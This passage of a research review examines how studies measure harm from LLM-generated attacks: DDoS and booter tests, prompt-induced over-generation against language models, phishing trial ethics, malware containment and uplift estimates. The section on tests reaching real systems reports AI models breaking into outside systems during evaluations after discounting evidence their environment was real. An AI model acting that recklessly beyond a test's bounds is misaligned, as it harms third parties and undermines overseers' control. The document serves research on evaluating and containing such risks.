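The researchers took several precautions to protect other people's networks:

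- Kopp and colleagues consulted national authorities and warned both the internet exchange and the provider that would carry the traffic. They used a network without customers, made sure that the exchange had capacity to spare, and kept the attacks short. They could also withdraw the target's addresses immediately, but never had to do so because of harm to others.
- Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, got their network operators' consent and gave the target server its own 1 Gbps connection. They spent less than $140 on 15 booters and avoided services that advertised networks of hijacked devices.
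- Santanna and colleagues aimed the attacks at an address reserved for the test, while security teams from the university and its network provider helped to monitor the traffic.

Even so, the money went to people who sell attacks, and the traffic came through other people's misconfigured machines. Douglas, Santanna and colleagues (2017) argue in *Booters* that a booter might in principle be justified if it never used third parties' systems without permission, but that existing booters are unlikely to meet the conditions. Researchers who run LLM-written code entirely on their own machines avoid both problems.

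The booter studies also show that an attack can interfere with its own measurement. Santanna and colleagues' recording equipment was overloaded and missed some of the traffic. They noticed only because the network provider had measured higher rates, and they then had to estimate the missing traffic. In the premium test, the attack filled the team's 10 Gbps connection and disrupted its link to the provider, so the incoming traffic suddenly dropped. Someone looking only at the traffic would have thought the attack was weakening when its effect was greatest.

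These studies mainly measured the attack traffic rather than the experience of users. The address in the 2013 tests had no service running on it, so there was no response time to record. The app-store study, by contrast, scored the effect but gave no figure for the traffic that caused it. A study that reported both the traffic and its effect would be much easier to apply to other servers.

### From a small server to a protected service

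Suppose a service can handle $C$ requests per second and normally receives $b$. If an attack sends $a$ requests per second and a filter lets through a share $p$ of them, the service becomes overloaded when

$$b + pa > C$$

A small server with no filter might handle 200 requests per second and normally receive 50, so more than 150 attack requests per second would overload it. A large service might handle 20,000, normally receive 5,000 and let through only 1% of attack requests. Overloading it would take more than 1.5 million attack requests per second, 10,000 times as many. These numbers are invented and real services have other limits, but the example shows why a program could score 1.00 on the first server and have no noticeable effect on the second.

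Older evidence suggests that attackers themselves valued protection. All 15 booters that Karami and colleagues tested kept their websites behind Cloudflare, a company that filters attack traffic, partly because rival booters attacked them. But Cloudflare also hid where the sites were hosted, so its popularity isn't a reliable measure of how well the filtering worked.

A result from a small server can still be relevant, because many victims are small. Karami and colleagues found in leaked and publicly visible booter records that the targets were mainly home connections and gaming servers. Santanna and colleagues describe bought attacks that cut Dutch schools off from the internet, although many of the schools had connections of 1 Gbps or more. One series of attacks forced the cancellation of online exams for hundreds of students.

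A high score on a test server is weak evidence of uplift, because an LLM app that writes attack code supplies only the code, while a booter also supplies the machines and the bandwidth. In the 2014–15 tests, the cheapest booter subscription cost $2.50 a month.

### Overloading the language model itself

Language models can also be the target of denial-of-service attacks. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists higher costs, slower responses and wasted processor time among the effects. In one form of this attack, a prompt makes the model write far more than it should. The length of the output harms the company that runs the model and the model's other users, even if the text is harmless nonsense.

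Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, measure this with the *over-generation factor*:

$$\text{OGF} = \frac{L}{C}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. $C$ is now the model's context window, the number of tokens it is designed to handle at once, rather than a server's capacity. The researchers also recorded how long each answer took and how often the model *stalled*, meaning it reached the length limit without finishing.

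They tested four small, openly available models 1,000 times each and compared the results with a baseline without the attack text:

| Model | OGF, baseline → attack | Stalled, baseline → attack | Average time, baseline → attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 → 2.70 | 2.3% → 46.0% | 49 s → 220 s |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 → 2.04 | 0.2% → 28.7% | 40 s → 289 s |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82 → 1.52 | 1.8% → 0.3% | 49 s → 83 s |
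| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.09 → 0.50 | 0% → 0% | 9 s → 53 s |

The baseline matters here too, because Pythia's answers were long even without an attack. Its OGF of 1.52 under attack is less than double its normal level. Llama-2-13B-chat has the lowest OGF under attack, but the attack made its answers more than five times as long.

The score also depends on the length limit. The researchers allowed up to 16,384 tokens, four times Phi-3's context window, so its OGF could not exceed 4. If a company limited answers to 1,000 tokens, the same model could score at most about 0.24.

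Dividing by the context window makes it hard to compare models by cost. Phi-3's answers under attack averaged about 11,000 tokens. An answer of that length from a model with a million-token window would have an OGF of only 0.01, even if it cost more to produce.

All of these readings come from the attacker's own request. To find out whether the service gets worse for other users, researchers would have to send ordinary requests at the same time and measure how much longer they take.

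## Consent, containment and what researchers may release

To test whether harmful output works, researchers have to produce some of its effect while keeping that effect away from anyone who hasn't consented. This is mainly a technical problem for malware or server overload, but phishing is harder because researchers have to deceive someone to test it.

### What the recipients knew

People normally agree to take part in research after hearing what will happen to them. But someone who knows a phishing email is coming will look out for it, so the trial will measure how people behave when warned.

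Heiding and colleagues dealt with this by telling their volunteers only that they should expect marketing emails. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks research on people, had reviewed the plan and considered whether it used more personal information than necessary. After the trial, the researchers explained phishing to all participants and advised them how to reduce the amount of information about themselves online.

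Heiding and Lermen told their older volunteers that they were joining a behavioural study on emails, and an IRB approved this. Anyone who clicked was taken straight to a page about the study, but the paper describes no debriefing for the 96 people who didn't click, so some of them may still not know that the emails were tests. One man who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam. Older people have a lot to gain from this research, but someone who has just escaped a real scam may find a test more upsetting than a student would.

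Czybik and colleagues didn't ask the staff in Braunschweig for consent, because their trial was part of compulsory phishing training. Like many European institutions, the two involved had no IRB, so their data protection officers approved the study instead. The university's administration and security officer reviewed it, and the personnel council, an elected body that represents staff, approved the compulsory training. Staff received a debriefing afterwards. The researchers read all the personalised emails before sending them and removed four with inappropriate content.

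Staff couldn't withdraw their results either. To delete one person's result, the team would have needed a record of who had clicked, but the personnel council had insisted on anonymity so that the university couldn't punish anyone. Czybik and colleagues describe this as one possible compromise and not a template for other studies, but they may overestimate how hard it is to let people withdraw while keeping them anonymous. Each link contained a random code, so a recipient could perhaps have quoted the code on an anonymous form and asked the team to delete the matching record. This would only have worked for people who still had the email, and the university had asked staff to delete anything suspicious.

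Employees in some company studies are told even less. The staff in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) knew in general that their employer might send simulated phishing, but nobody asked for their consent to the study or debriefed them. Those who fell for an email learned that it was phishing only if they were in the one group that received training as part of the test. The researchers saw only anonymised data.

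The company also didn't record the passwords that people typed into its simulated phishing page or check whether they were correct. This is a sensible protection, but it makes the measurement less precise, because someone who types nonsense into a page they distrust counts the same as someone who gives away a real password.

Surveys can be more open with participants. Francia and colleagues told theirs that the messages were fictional and AI-generated, so the study didn't need to deceive anyone.

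| Study | What people knew beforehand | Asked for consent | Debriefed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Targeted marketing emails | Yes | Everyone |
| Heiding and Lermen | A behavioural study on emails | Yes | People who clicked |
| Czybik and colleagues | Phishing training, without dates | No | Everyone |
| *Phishing in Organizations* | Their employer might send simulated phishing | No | No, but one group got feedback after falling for an email |
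| Francia and colleagues | Fictional, AI-generated messages | Yes | No deception to explain |

### The case for and against deception

The main argument for deceiving participants is that no other method measures how people respond to a real attack. Attackers don't warn their victims, and survey answers don't predict clicks. The risk to each person also seems small, since the link leads to a harmless page. But people can't really consent to something that researchers have hidden from them. They may feel humiliated when they find out, or begin to distrust genuine messages from their employer.

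Two older documents help in weighing these arguments. The Belmont Report (1979), the basis for much of US research ethics, allows researchers to withhold information from participants if the study requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. The Menlo Report (2012), published by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts Belmont's principles to computing. Among them are respect for persons, which includes letting people decide whether to take part, and beneficence, which means limiting harm and seeking benefit.

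Czybik and colleagues rely on beneficence to justify going without consent. They argue that the trial added very little risk because the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway. This is convincing for the risk of clicking a link, but less so for the personalised emails. To write those, the team searched the web for information about thousands of employees and had a language model profile each one, which an ordinary training exercise wouldn't have done. The information was public, and the team kept the profiles on its own servers and planned to delete them after the study. But respect for persons concerns a person's permission, and a low risk of harm doesn't replace that.

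Heiding and colleagues meet the Belmont Report's conditions more clearly. They had a good reason to hide the purpose of the emails, clicking did no damage, and every recipient got an explanation afterwards. But their design also affected a well-known university, whose name appeared in the experts' email without its agreement. Debriefing the recipients doesn't show whether the university would have objected.

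It is hard to say how much distress these trials cause. Heiding and Lermen report that several participants appreciated what they had learned, but participants who felt foolish or angry may have been less likely to say so. A short anonymous questionnaire for all participants, including those who didn't click, would provide better evidence.

Whether researchers need to deceive participants also depends on what they want to know. To estimate how often unsuspecting people click, they can't warn participants in advance. If they only want to know whether AI-written emails work better than human-written ones, they can warn both groups equally and compare the results. A warning may affect one kind of email more than the other, but this option still weakens the case for deception in studies of uplift.

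One compromise is to ask volunteers to consent in advance to receiving test messages, some of them misleading, at unspecified times over the next few months. With a long enough delay, most would probably stop watching for them. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't, but the researchers would at least have permission for the deception.

*Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a small trial in which 51 student volunteers consented to phishing simulations and training. The researchers debriefed them and made clear that nobody had compromised their real accounts. The university's IRB classed the work as low-risk educational research and didn't require a full review. But the researchers recruited partly through classroom announcements, and students may find it harder to refuse a request from their own department than one from strangers.

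Conferences now review these choices as well. USENIX Security, which published the Braunschweig trial, required papers for its 2026 conference to include an appendix on ethics. Authors had to identify the people and organisations that their work could affect and explain why they went ahead. This gives researchers a reason to plan carefully, but reviewers see the paper only after the emails have gone out, so rejecting a badly run trial can't protect the people who were in it.

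### People who never joined the study

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues collected posts from 200 Instagram users but sent them no phishing emails, to avoid deceiving them. They instead surveyed paid raters, with IRB approval. The raters didn't know the survey was about AI-generated phishing, but anyone who misjudged a phishing email received advice at the end on how to spot one.

This protected the Instagram users from deception but not from profiling. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues defend their use of the data by saying that the posts were public and no emails were sent. But someone who posts holiday photos publicly may still object when a language model uses them to plan a scam. Heiding and colleagues discuss a similar concern from the philosopher Thomas Ploug, who argues that AI can combine scattered public information on a large scale to make sensitive predictions that weren't possible before.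 They share the concern but doubt that anyone can prevent such profiling in practice.

The choice of model also affects privacy. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used GPT-4o to describe screenshots of the posts, which meant sending them to an outside company. Francia and colleagues also used a commercial model, and note that OpenAI may by default keep what users send for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Their participants had at least supplied their own job details for the study. Czybik and colleagues kept the staff profiles in-house by using smaller models, which probably also lowered the trial's click rate.

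### Keeping code and traffic contained

Researchers contain malware mainly with isolated machines, restricted or simulated internet connections and fake data. Liu and colleagues also limited how much memory each container could use.

Many teams delete the material afterwards. Hou and colleagues ran their experiments on virtual machines and deleted all the artefacts at the end. This prevents anyone from later stealing the malware or running it by accident, but nobody can check the MEE scores against the programs that were scored. An encrypted archive with restricted access would have allowed such checks at a small additional risk.

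### Test apps in live stores

Containment is harder when researchers test a public platform. Hou and colleagues made two versions of each of their test apps containing phishing addresses, one public and one that only selected users could open. They deleted all the apps when the experiment ended, and conclude that the apps posed no real-world threat.

That is probably close to the truth, since the addresses came from an openly available dataset and gave attackers little that they didn't already have. But deleting an app doesn't undo what happened while it was online, and the paper doesn't report how long the public versions were available or whether strangers used them. If an ordinary user had brought up one of the addresses and opened it, they would have been in real danger.

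The team could have lowered this risk by using addresses of phishing sites that had already gone offline. Many security lists would still have included them, so the apps would have tested the stores' checks in much the same way. A limited-access app was safer still, but it couldn't show whether a store would catch a public one.

Researchers can also learn about a store's checks from the apps already in it. *GPTracker* (2025) describes a study that found 50 malicious domains in 446 custom GPTs, 33 of them labelled as phishing. This shows that harmful addresses were getting into the store without the researchers adding any. The study doesn't show how a store would treat addresses hidden in a knowledge file, the more specific question Hou and colleagues asked.

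### When tests reached real systems

In 2026 several AI companies found that their own tests had reached systems outside the test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

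Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in these four cases. It still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar incidents, which Meta and Google confirmed.

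The Anthropic cases happened because the test environment had a route to the internet and the models acted recklessly. Without the route, the reckless behavior would have stayed inside the test, and a more careful model might have detected that the systems were real and stopped, even with the route open. Network isolation is safer to rely on than a model's caution, because researchers can check it before the test begins. They can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, confirm that the attempt fails, and have a separate machine monitor for any traffic that gets out.

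A gap like this matters more for an agent than for most of the programs in the earlier studies. A program that contacts one fixed address will fail if that address is blocked, but an agent with a goal can try other routes, so one forgotten connection may be enough for it to reach outside systems. Telling the agent to avoid dangerous actions, as Truong-Le and colleagues did when they tested skills, is a useful additional safeguard but a poor substitute for a closed network.

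### PromptLock, a prototype taken for criminal malware

Files can also leave containment when researchers upload them. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock on VirusTotal, and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program used a language model to write its scripts as it ran.

Researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering identified PromptLock as their own prototype, which they had uploaded to VirusTotal during testing. ESET had already suspected that it was a proof of concept and not malware in active use, but many headlines presented it as a new criminal threat.

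There is no sign that PromptLock harmed anyone, but the mistake shows that scanning a file with VirusTotal also releases it, because one of VirusTotal's main purposes is to share the files it receives with security companies. A team can keep a program on an isolated machine and still distribute copies by uploading it to VirusTotal to check whether antivirus software detects it.

Such uploads can also distort the evidence about real attacks. Anyone who repeats Lin and colleagues' search of VirusTotal's records for signs of criminal use may find programs that other researchers wrote. Teams could avoid this by running antivirus products on their own isolated machines, although they would have far fewer products to test against. If they need VirusTotal, they could put a contact address in the file or tell the service and the main antivirus companies in advance. Adding an address might affect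 detection, so they would have to test for that.

### Reporting malicious apps and skills

Researchers who find a harmful app in a public store usually report it before they publish. Three teams give figures for what happened next:

| Study | Reported | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 157 skills | 157 | 100% |
| *GPTracker* | 1,804 custom GPTs | 1,316 within two weeks | 73% |
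| Hou and colleagues | 2,587 custom GPTs | 1,643 by the time of submission | 64% |

(The *GPTracker* row covers only the first of two reports to OpenAI.)

The skill registries look more responsive than OpenAI, but the reports they received were easier to act on. Liu and colleagues sent them a short list of packages, each already examined by two people. The other teams sent OpenAI many more apps, and the app-store team described its own as only potentially problematic. Some of the apps that stayed up may not have warranted removal.

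Liu and colleagues treat the complete removal as independent confirmation that their dataset is accurate. The removal is fairly weak evidence, because a registry that doesn't vet its skills might delete everything a credible researcher reports.

Removing a skill from the two registries also has a limited effect. They mainly index skills that publishers store elsewhere, so this doesn't necessarily delete the original, and it doesn't uninstall copies that people already have. Liu and colleagues point out that users had no way to tell the malicious skills from harmless ones during the three months before the reports.

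### Replication and misuse

Researchers have to decide how much of the harmful material to publish. Others need enough detail to check the results, but the same detail might help an attacker.

Czybik and colleagues published their prompts but not the program that turns an email address into a personalised phishing email. The code record is open only to official security institutions and academic collaborators doing related research, who need an ethical review and a confidentiality agreement. The team also withheld participants' data to protect their privacy.

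Their reasoning about the code isn't entirely consistent. In discussing the threat, they describe the workflow as straightforward to implement with moderate technical effort, but in defending their release decision, they say a similar attack would take notable effort without the code. Both claims could be true, since a skilled programmer might rebuild the program in a few days while a novice couldn't. In that case, withholding the code mainly hinders less skilled attackers, which is still worthwhile because they gain the most from a finished tool.

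Francia and colleagues published their prompt with placeholders for the personal details. They argue that the benefit of helping defenders understand personalised phishing justifies the remaining risk. Heiding and Lermen printed a complete example of a request and the email it produced, and planned to release all the code and data from their tests of the models' safeguards. The release would make it easier to repeat the tests on newer models, but some of the requests may keep working until companies fix the weaknesses.

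Liu and colleagues publicly released their dataset of 157 malicious skills and the pipeline that found them. In the paper, they redacted the hidden code in one example and left out its decoded form. If the public dataset contains the original files, the redaction hides the code only from readers who don't download the dataset. Releasing the skills is still easier to justify than releasing a new phishing tool, because attackers had already published them and defenders need real examples to test their detectors on. But access on request would have served most defenders almost as well.

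Replication often doesn't require the dangerous parts of a study. Anyone can recalculate the effect of personalisation in Braunschweig from the published click counts, without seeing the emails. Hou and colleagues could also have filled the main gaps in their reporting, such as the number of test accounts and the scoring rule, without giving an attacker anything useful.

Researchers would still need the prompts and the programs to rerun the tests exactly, and even then a change of model could alter the result. For older studies, a restricted archive of the original outputs may therefore be more useful than the prompts, because other researchers could rerun the same programs and check the scores.

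## From a measured effect to an estimate of harm

A controlled test can show that people click on an email or that a program encrypts files. To estimate harm, researchers also need to know how many attackers would use the output, what would stop them and how much their victims would lose. The tests described so far measure very little of this.

### Why a capability is not yet a risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that researchers too often treat a model's success at a task as direct evidence of danger. Risk assessment normally has three parts: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. A capability test identifies a hazard and helps estimate its frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But how often they use it also depends on whether it saves them money,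 reaches more victims, requires little skill and gets past defences. The consequences depend on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables people who couldn't carry out attacks before to do so.

Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been available since November 2022 and language models can write fluent emails with little effort. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. If that closure reduced phishing so much, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had limited attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that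 only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing an email is would not measure how useful it is to those scammers.

The FBI figures weaken the common claim that rising phishing reports are a sign of a growing threat. Heiding and colleagues, for example, cite an increase from around 115,000 reported cases in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. If 2023 was no worse than 2022, nearly all of that increase happened by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was only a month old.

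But a flat total doesn't show that AI made no difference. According to a security company's figures cited by Czybik and colleagues, personalised phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. Attackers could therefore do much more damage by using AI to personalise a small share of their emails, without noticeably changing the number of attacks. The more recent count cited by Francia and colleagues, 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, shows that phishing is still common, but not how many of the emails a model wrote or how much money victims lost.

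In their case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three models from 2024 or earlier on 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask. The models answered 90% to 99% of the questions and got 33% to 55% of them right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk to be only moderate, because the answers mostly helped people with some skill use known techniques a little faster.

### The case for testing early

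A great advantage of tests over loss figures is that researchers can run them before any damage occurs. Nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, and a limit that makes an attack impractical today, such as the need for an expert to set up the software, may disappear with the next model. On this view, researchers should test widely and treat a successful attack in a test as an early warning.

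Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework probably misses important factors, but they argue that researchers can't test everything and so still have to decide which dangers matter most. This is a reasonable argument about which tests to run first, and it doesn't weaken the case for testing before losses occur.

A recent case supports early warning. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes the first time the company found an attacker with a *zero-day* exploit (one that uses a flaw for which no fix exists yet) that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that, in which case there would have been no losses from wide use to count.

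The two points are compatible. A test can justify fixing a weakness now even if it doesn't predict how much damage the weakness would cause. Predicting the damage also requires estimating the steps between the measured effect and the harm.

### From 10,000 emails to nine victims

Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 phishing emails. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Share who get this far from the previous step | Number |
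|---|---|---|
| Sent | | 10,000 |
| Delivered | 60% | 6,000 |
| Clicked the link | 10% | 600 |
| Entered a password | 30% | 180 |
| Lost money | 5% | 9 |

If each victim loses $2,000 on average, the total loss is $18,000. In general,

$$L = N \times d \times c \times e \times s \times v$$

where $N$ is the number of emails sent, $d$ the share delivered, $c$ the share of those that draw a click, $e$ the share of clickers who enter a password, $s$ the share of those who then lose money, and $v$ the average loss. The phishing trials measured $c$, sometimes with $d$ fixed by letting the emails through the filter. They didn't measure $e$, $s$ or $v$.

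Because the formula is a product, halving any one term halves the loss:

| Change to the example | Victims | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | $18,000 |
| Click rate rises from 10% to 20% | 18 | $36,000 |
| A better filter cuts delivery from 60% to 6% | 0.9 | $1,800 |
| A second login check cuts the last rate from 5% to 1% | 1.8 | $3,600 |
| Click rate rises to 20%, but password entry falls to 20% | 12 | $24,000 |

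In the last row, many of the extra clicks come from people who stop at the password page, so doubling the clicks doesn't double the harm.

Errors in these values multiply too. If the true values of $c$, $e$ and $s$ could each be between half and double the assumed value, the loss could be between $2,250 and $144,000, so a very precise click rate doesn't help much when the later rates are guesses.

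### Uplift needs a second calculation

The $18,000 isn't the harm caused by the AI tool, because the attacker might have sent phishing emails anyway. To estimate uplift, researchers have to repeat the calculation for the same attacker without the tool. Here are three options for the attacker in the example, with the same delivery rate and the same rates after the click:

| Method | Emails sent | Click rate | Victims | Loss |
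|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 10,000 | 10% | 9 | $18,000 |
| One generic email, no AI | 10,000 | 6% | 5.4 | $10,800 |
| Personalised by hand | 500 | 24% | 1.1 | $2,160 |

The handwritten emails have by far the highest click rate, but the attacker has time for only 500 of them. Without AI, this attacker would do the most damage with the generic email, so the uplift from AI is $18,000 minus $10,800, or $7,200. Comparing AI with the handwritten emails would more than double that figure. In a trial that compared only click rates, AI would appear to make the attacker worse at phishing.

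The uplift also depends on the attacker. It is the full $18,000 for someone who couldn't have run any campaign without the tool, but a specialised criminal app may provide no uplift to someone who could get the same emails from an ordinary chatbot. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend comparing AI with the tools attackers already use, as well as with no AI.

Uplift can also be saved time. An attacker who finishes in an hour instead of a day might stop there, and the victims would lose no more than before. The attacker might also use the rest of the day to attack more people. A test can measure the time saved, but learning how attackers use that time requires evidence about their behavior.

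### What three cents pays for

The best recent cost figure comes from the Braunschweig trial. Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches for 4,010 people. They estimate that renting the graphics processor that ran their models would have cost about $100, based on 50.5 hours at $2 an hour. Together that is $120, or about $0.03 per email. Writing 100 emails by hand took nearly 12 hours. (Czybik and colleagues also give a budget of $150 for 3,310 people in their introduction, which would be about $0.045 each.)

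The three cents per email cover searching, profiling and writing, but not building and testing the system, collecting the addresses, or sending the emails. Heiding and colleagues estimated that their own system cost $16,120 to develop, assuming 260 hours at $62 an hour. If the Braunschweig system had cost as much to build and its makers had used it only once, each email would have cost about $4.05 instead of $0.03. The real figure could be much lower, since Czybik and colleagues describe their system as fairly simple to implement. But an attacker's cost per email gets close to three cents only if they reuse the system many times or get it from someone else.

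### The estimate of 50 times more profit

Heiding and colleagues went further and estimated the attacker's profit. They concluded in 2024 that AI could raise it by up to 50 times for large audiences, and Heiding and colleagues kept that figure in the 2026 journal version. Their hourly profit figures follow from

$$\text{profit per hour} = \frac{m\,p\,q - C}{t} - w$$

where $m$ is the payoff from a successful attack, $p$ the click rate, $q$ the chance that a click leads to a payoff, $C$ the running cost per email, $t$ the hours of human work per email, and $w$ the hourly wage the attacker gives up.

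| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | $136 | An industry estimate |
| Click rate | 54% for both AI and human experts | Their trial with 101 volunteers |
| Chance that a click pays | 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% | Sales rates in legitimate online marketing |
| Work per email | 1 minute with AI, 30 minutes for an expert | Their own work |
| Running cost per email | $0.05 with AI, $0.01 for an expert | Their own spending and the price of web addresses |
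| Wage given up | $34.55 in the US; abroad, $5.47 (2024 version) or $2.25 (2026 version) | US, Russian and global averages |

The chance that a click makes money is the least well supported of these figures. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used the rate at which visitors to legitimate websites buy something, and they acknowledge that the rate for crime may differ. They also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, so their profit estimates are probably too high.

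The factor of 50 seems to be a ratio of hourly profits. In the 2024 version, with the highest payoff rate and the Russian wage, AI earns $338.60 an hour and a human expert $6.10, a factor of about 56. In the other five combinations the expert loses money, so the ratio is meaningless. With the lower foreign wage of the 2026 version, the same comparison gives a factor of 36, or 82 at the middle payoff rate. The ratio varies this much because the expert's profit is close to zero. A safer claim is that, under these assumptions, the activity hardly pays for a human expert but often pays with AI.

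A bigger problem is that the model uses 30 minutes of expert time per recipient, although the experts in the trial wrote a single email for their whole group. Spread over 25 people, 30 minutes comes to 1.2 minutes each. At the US wage and the middle payoff rate, this would change the expert's result from a loss of $31.10 an hour to a gain of about $51, compared with $65.70 for AI. Heiding and colleagues reasonably point out that one email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied audience. But the 54% click rate was measured with the shared email, so the model combines it with the time needed for a method that the experts didn't use in the trial.

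The hourly figures also assume that the attacker never runs out of targets. For a fixed group of people, each AI email earns about as much as an expert's but takes 29 minutes less work. Both versions of the paper conclude that AI becomes more profitable than human experts for groups of around 5,000, even after paying for development. At the 2024 wage, the published figures give a threshold of about 6,200 people, which roughly fits that conclusion. But at $2.25 an hour, 29 minutes are worth only $1.09, and the threshold rises to around 15,500.

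Changing the click rate has an even larger effect. In the 2026 version, with the middle payoff rate and the foreign wage, an attacker has to target 9,878 people to recover the development cost. If the click rate were 10.4%, as it was for the personalised emails in Braunschweig, the attacker would have to target about 66,000 people. With the lowest payoff rate, the attacker would never recover the cost.

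These are estimates of the attacker's profit, not of harm. A victim may lose far more than the attacker gains, for instance if a company has to close for a week. Heiding and colleagues also exclude spying and sabotage, which aren't done for money.

### What people did with the tools

Test results would mean more alongside good evidence of what attackers do. App stores provide some evidence, but it's easy to misread. Hou and colleagues report that 54.58% of 469 flagged apps on Character.AI had more than 5,000 interactions, and that one had 31,763,232. The detectors flagged these apps mostly for sexual, violent or offensive content, not for helping with attacks. The counts also don't show what users asked for, so nearly all of the 31 million interactions may have been role-play.

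Lin and colleagues' usage counts are more relevant. The malicious apps they tested on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular apps from the site's main page. All of the malicious apps produced at least one usable piece of attack material. But the team had also selected them with a classifier for unsafe content in general, so many users may have wanted an uncensored chatbot for reasons other than attacks. A few very popular apps could also account for most of the average.

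Payments are better evidence of criminal demand. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in cryptocurrency, paid in 84 transactions between 20 July and 12 September 2023, to two addresses used by WormGPT's seller. The amounts matched the seller's prices. The seller may have had other addresses, so the total income could have been higher. But the researchers paid and never got access, and other buyers complained of the same thing. The payments show that people were willing to pay for a criminal chatbot, but not that they received one or used it to attack anyone.

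AI companies see actual misuse, and the misuse they report has become more serious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes attackers who mostly added AI to their existing methods, such as a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used it to work faster and make fewer mistakes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reports a shift from such productivity gains to new malware that uses AI while it runs. The February 2026 edition describes gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware, and the May 2026 edition describes "industrial-scale" use.

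These accounts are compatible, since most attackers may use AI for routine work while a few build something new. A case study proves that a kind of misuse has happened, but a collection of cases can't show how common it is. The number of known cases also rises when a company gets better at finding them.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction counts | How much people used an app | What they wanted, or whether anyone attacked |
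| WormGPT payments | Money sent to two known addresses | Whether buyers received or used anything |
| OpenAI's reports | Misuse that OpenAI detected on its own services | Undetected misuse, and most activity on other models |
| Google's reports | Misuse of Gemini, attacks its Mandiant staff investigated, and its own research | Attacks nobody investigated, or that left no sign of AI |
| Phishing totals | How much phishing people reported or monitors found | Who or what wrote it |

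OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. An AI company may therefore see an innocent-looking translation request and miss the scam it belongs to. It sees nothing when attackers run an open model on their own computers, as Czybik and colleagues assumed a careful attacker would.

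Google can sometimes link its model's output to a break-in, because it both runs a model and investigates break-ins. But investigators who recover a malicious script often can't tell whether a model wrote it. Company reports therefore probably miss a lot of misuse, and we can't tell from them how much.

### How results age

Many of the published scores come from 2023 and 2024 models. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, so an old failure is no evidence that current models would fail. None of the 22 exploits that Lin and colleagues ran against real software worked, but the services that produced them used models from 2023 or earlier. By May 2026, Google had described an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes came partly from AI. The two cases involve different people and software, but the earlier result is no longer reassuring.

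AI phishing emails improved quickly even between the early studies. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested emails by GPT-4. Heiding and colleagues judged that only 25% of the AI emails from that work had needed no changes, compared with 71% of their own AI emails a year later. An improvement is believable, but its size is uncertain because the researchers did the grading themselves and the 2023 percentages, which are all multiples of 25, may describe as few as four emails.

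Lukošiūtė and Swanda's "moderate" rating has also aged. They expected the share of correct answers to rise, and named developments that would make them more concerned, including an open model without safety training that answered their questions much more accurately, and freely available software that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. Anyone citing the rating today should first check whether either has happened.

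Old successes can also become outdated if a company strengthens a model's safeguards or withdraws the model, since the same request then no longer produces anything. This protection is weaker for open models, because attackers can keep a copy. The emails in the Braunschweig trial came from open models, so attackers will still be able to write emails at least that good in five years.

The harm also depends on whether those emails reach an inbox. The university's filter flagged almost none of them, but a language model can also check for phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked two models from 2024 how suspicious the 51 AI-written emails from their own trial were. GPT-4o flagged 15% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51. Claude raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate emails, but with so few emails, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 18%. A mail provider couldn't use a filter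 that blocked anywhere near that many genuine messages. If a later model can keep false alarms very low, most AI-written phishing might never reach an inbox, even if people would still click on it as often as in the trials.
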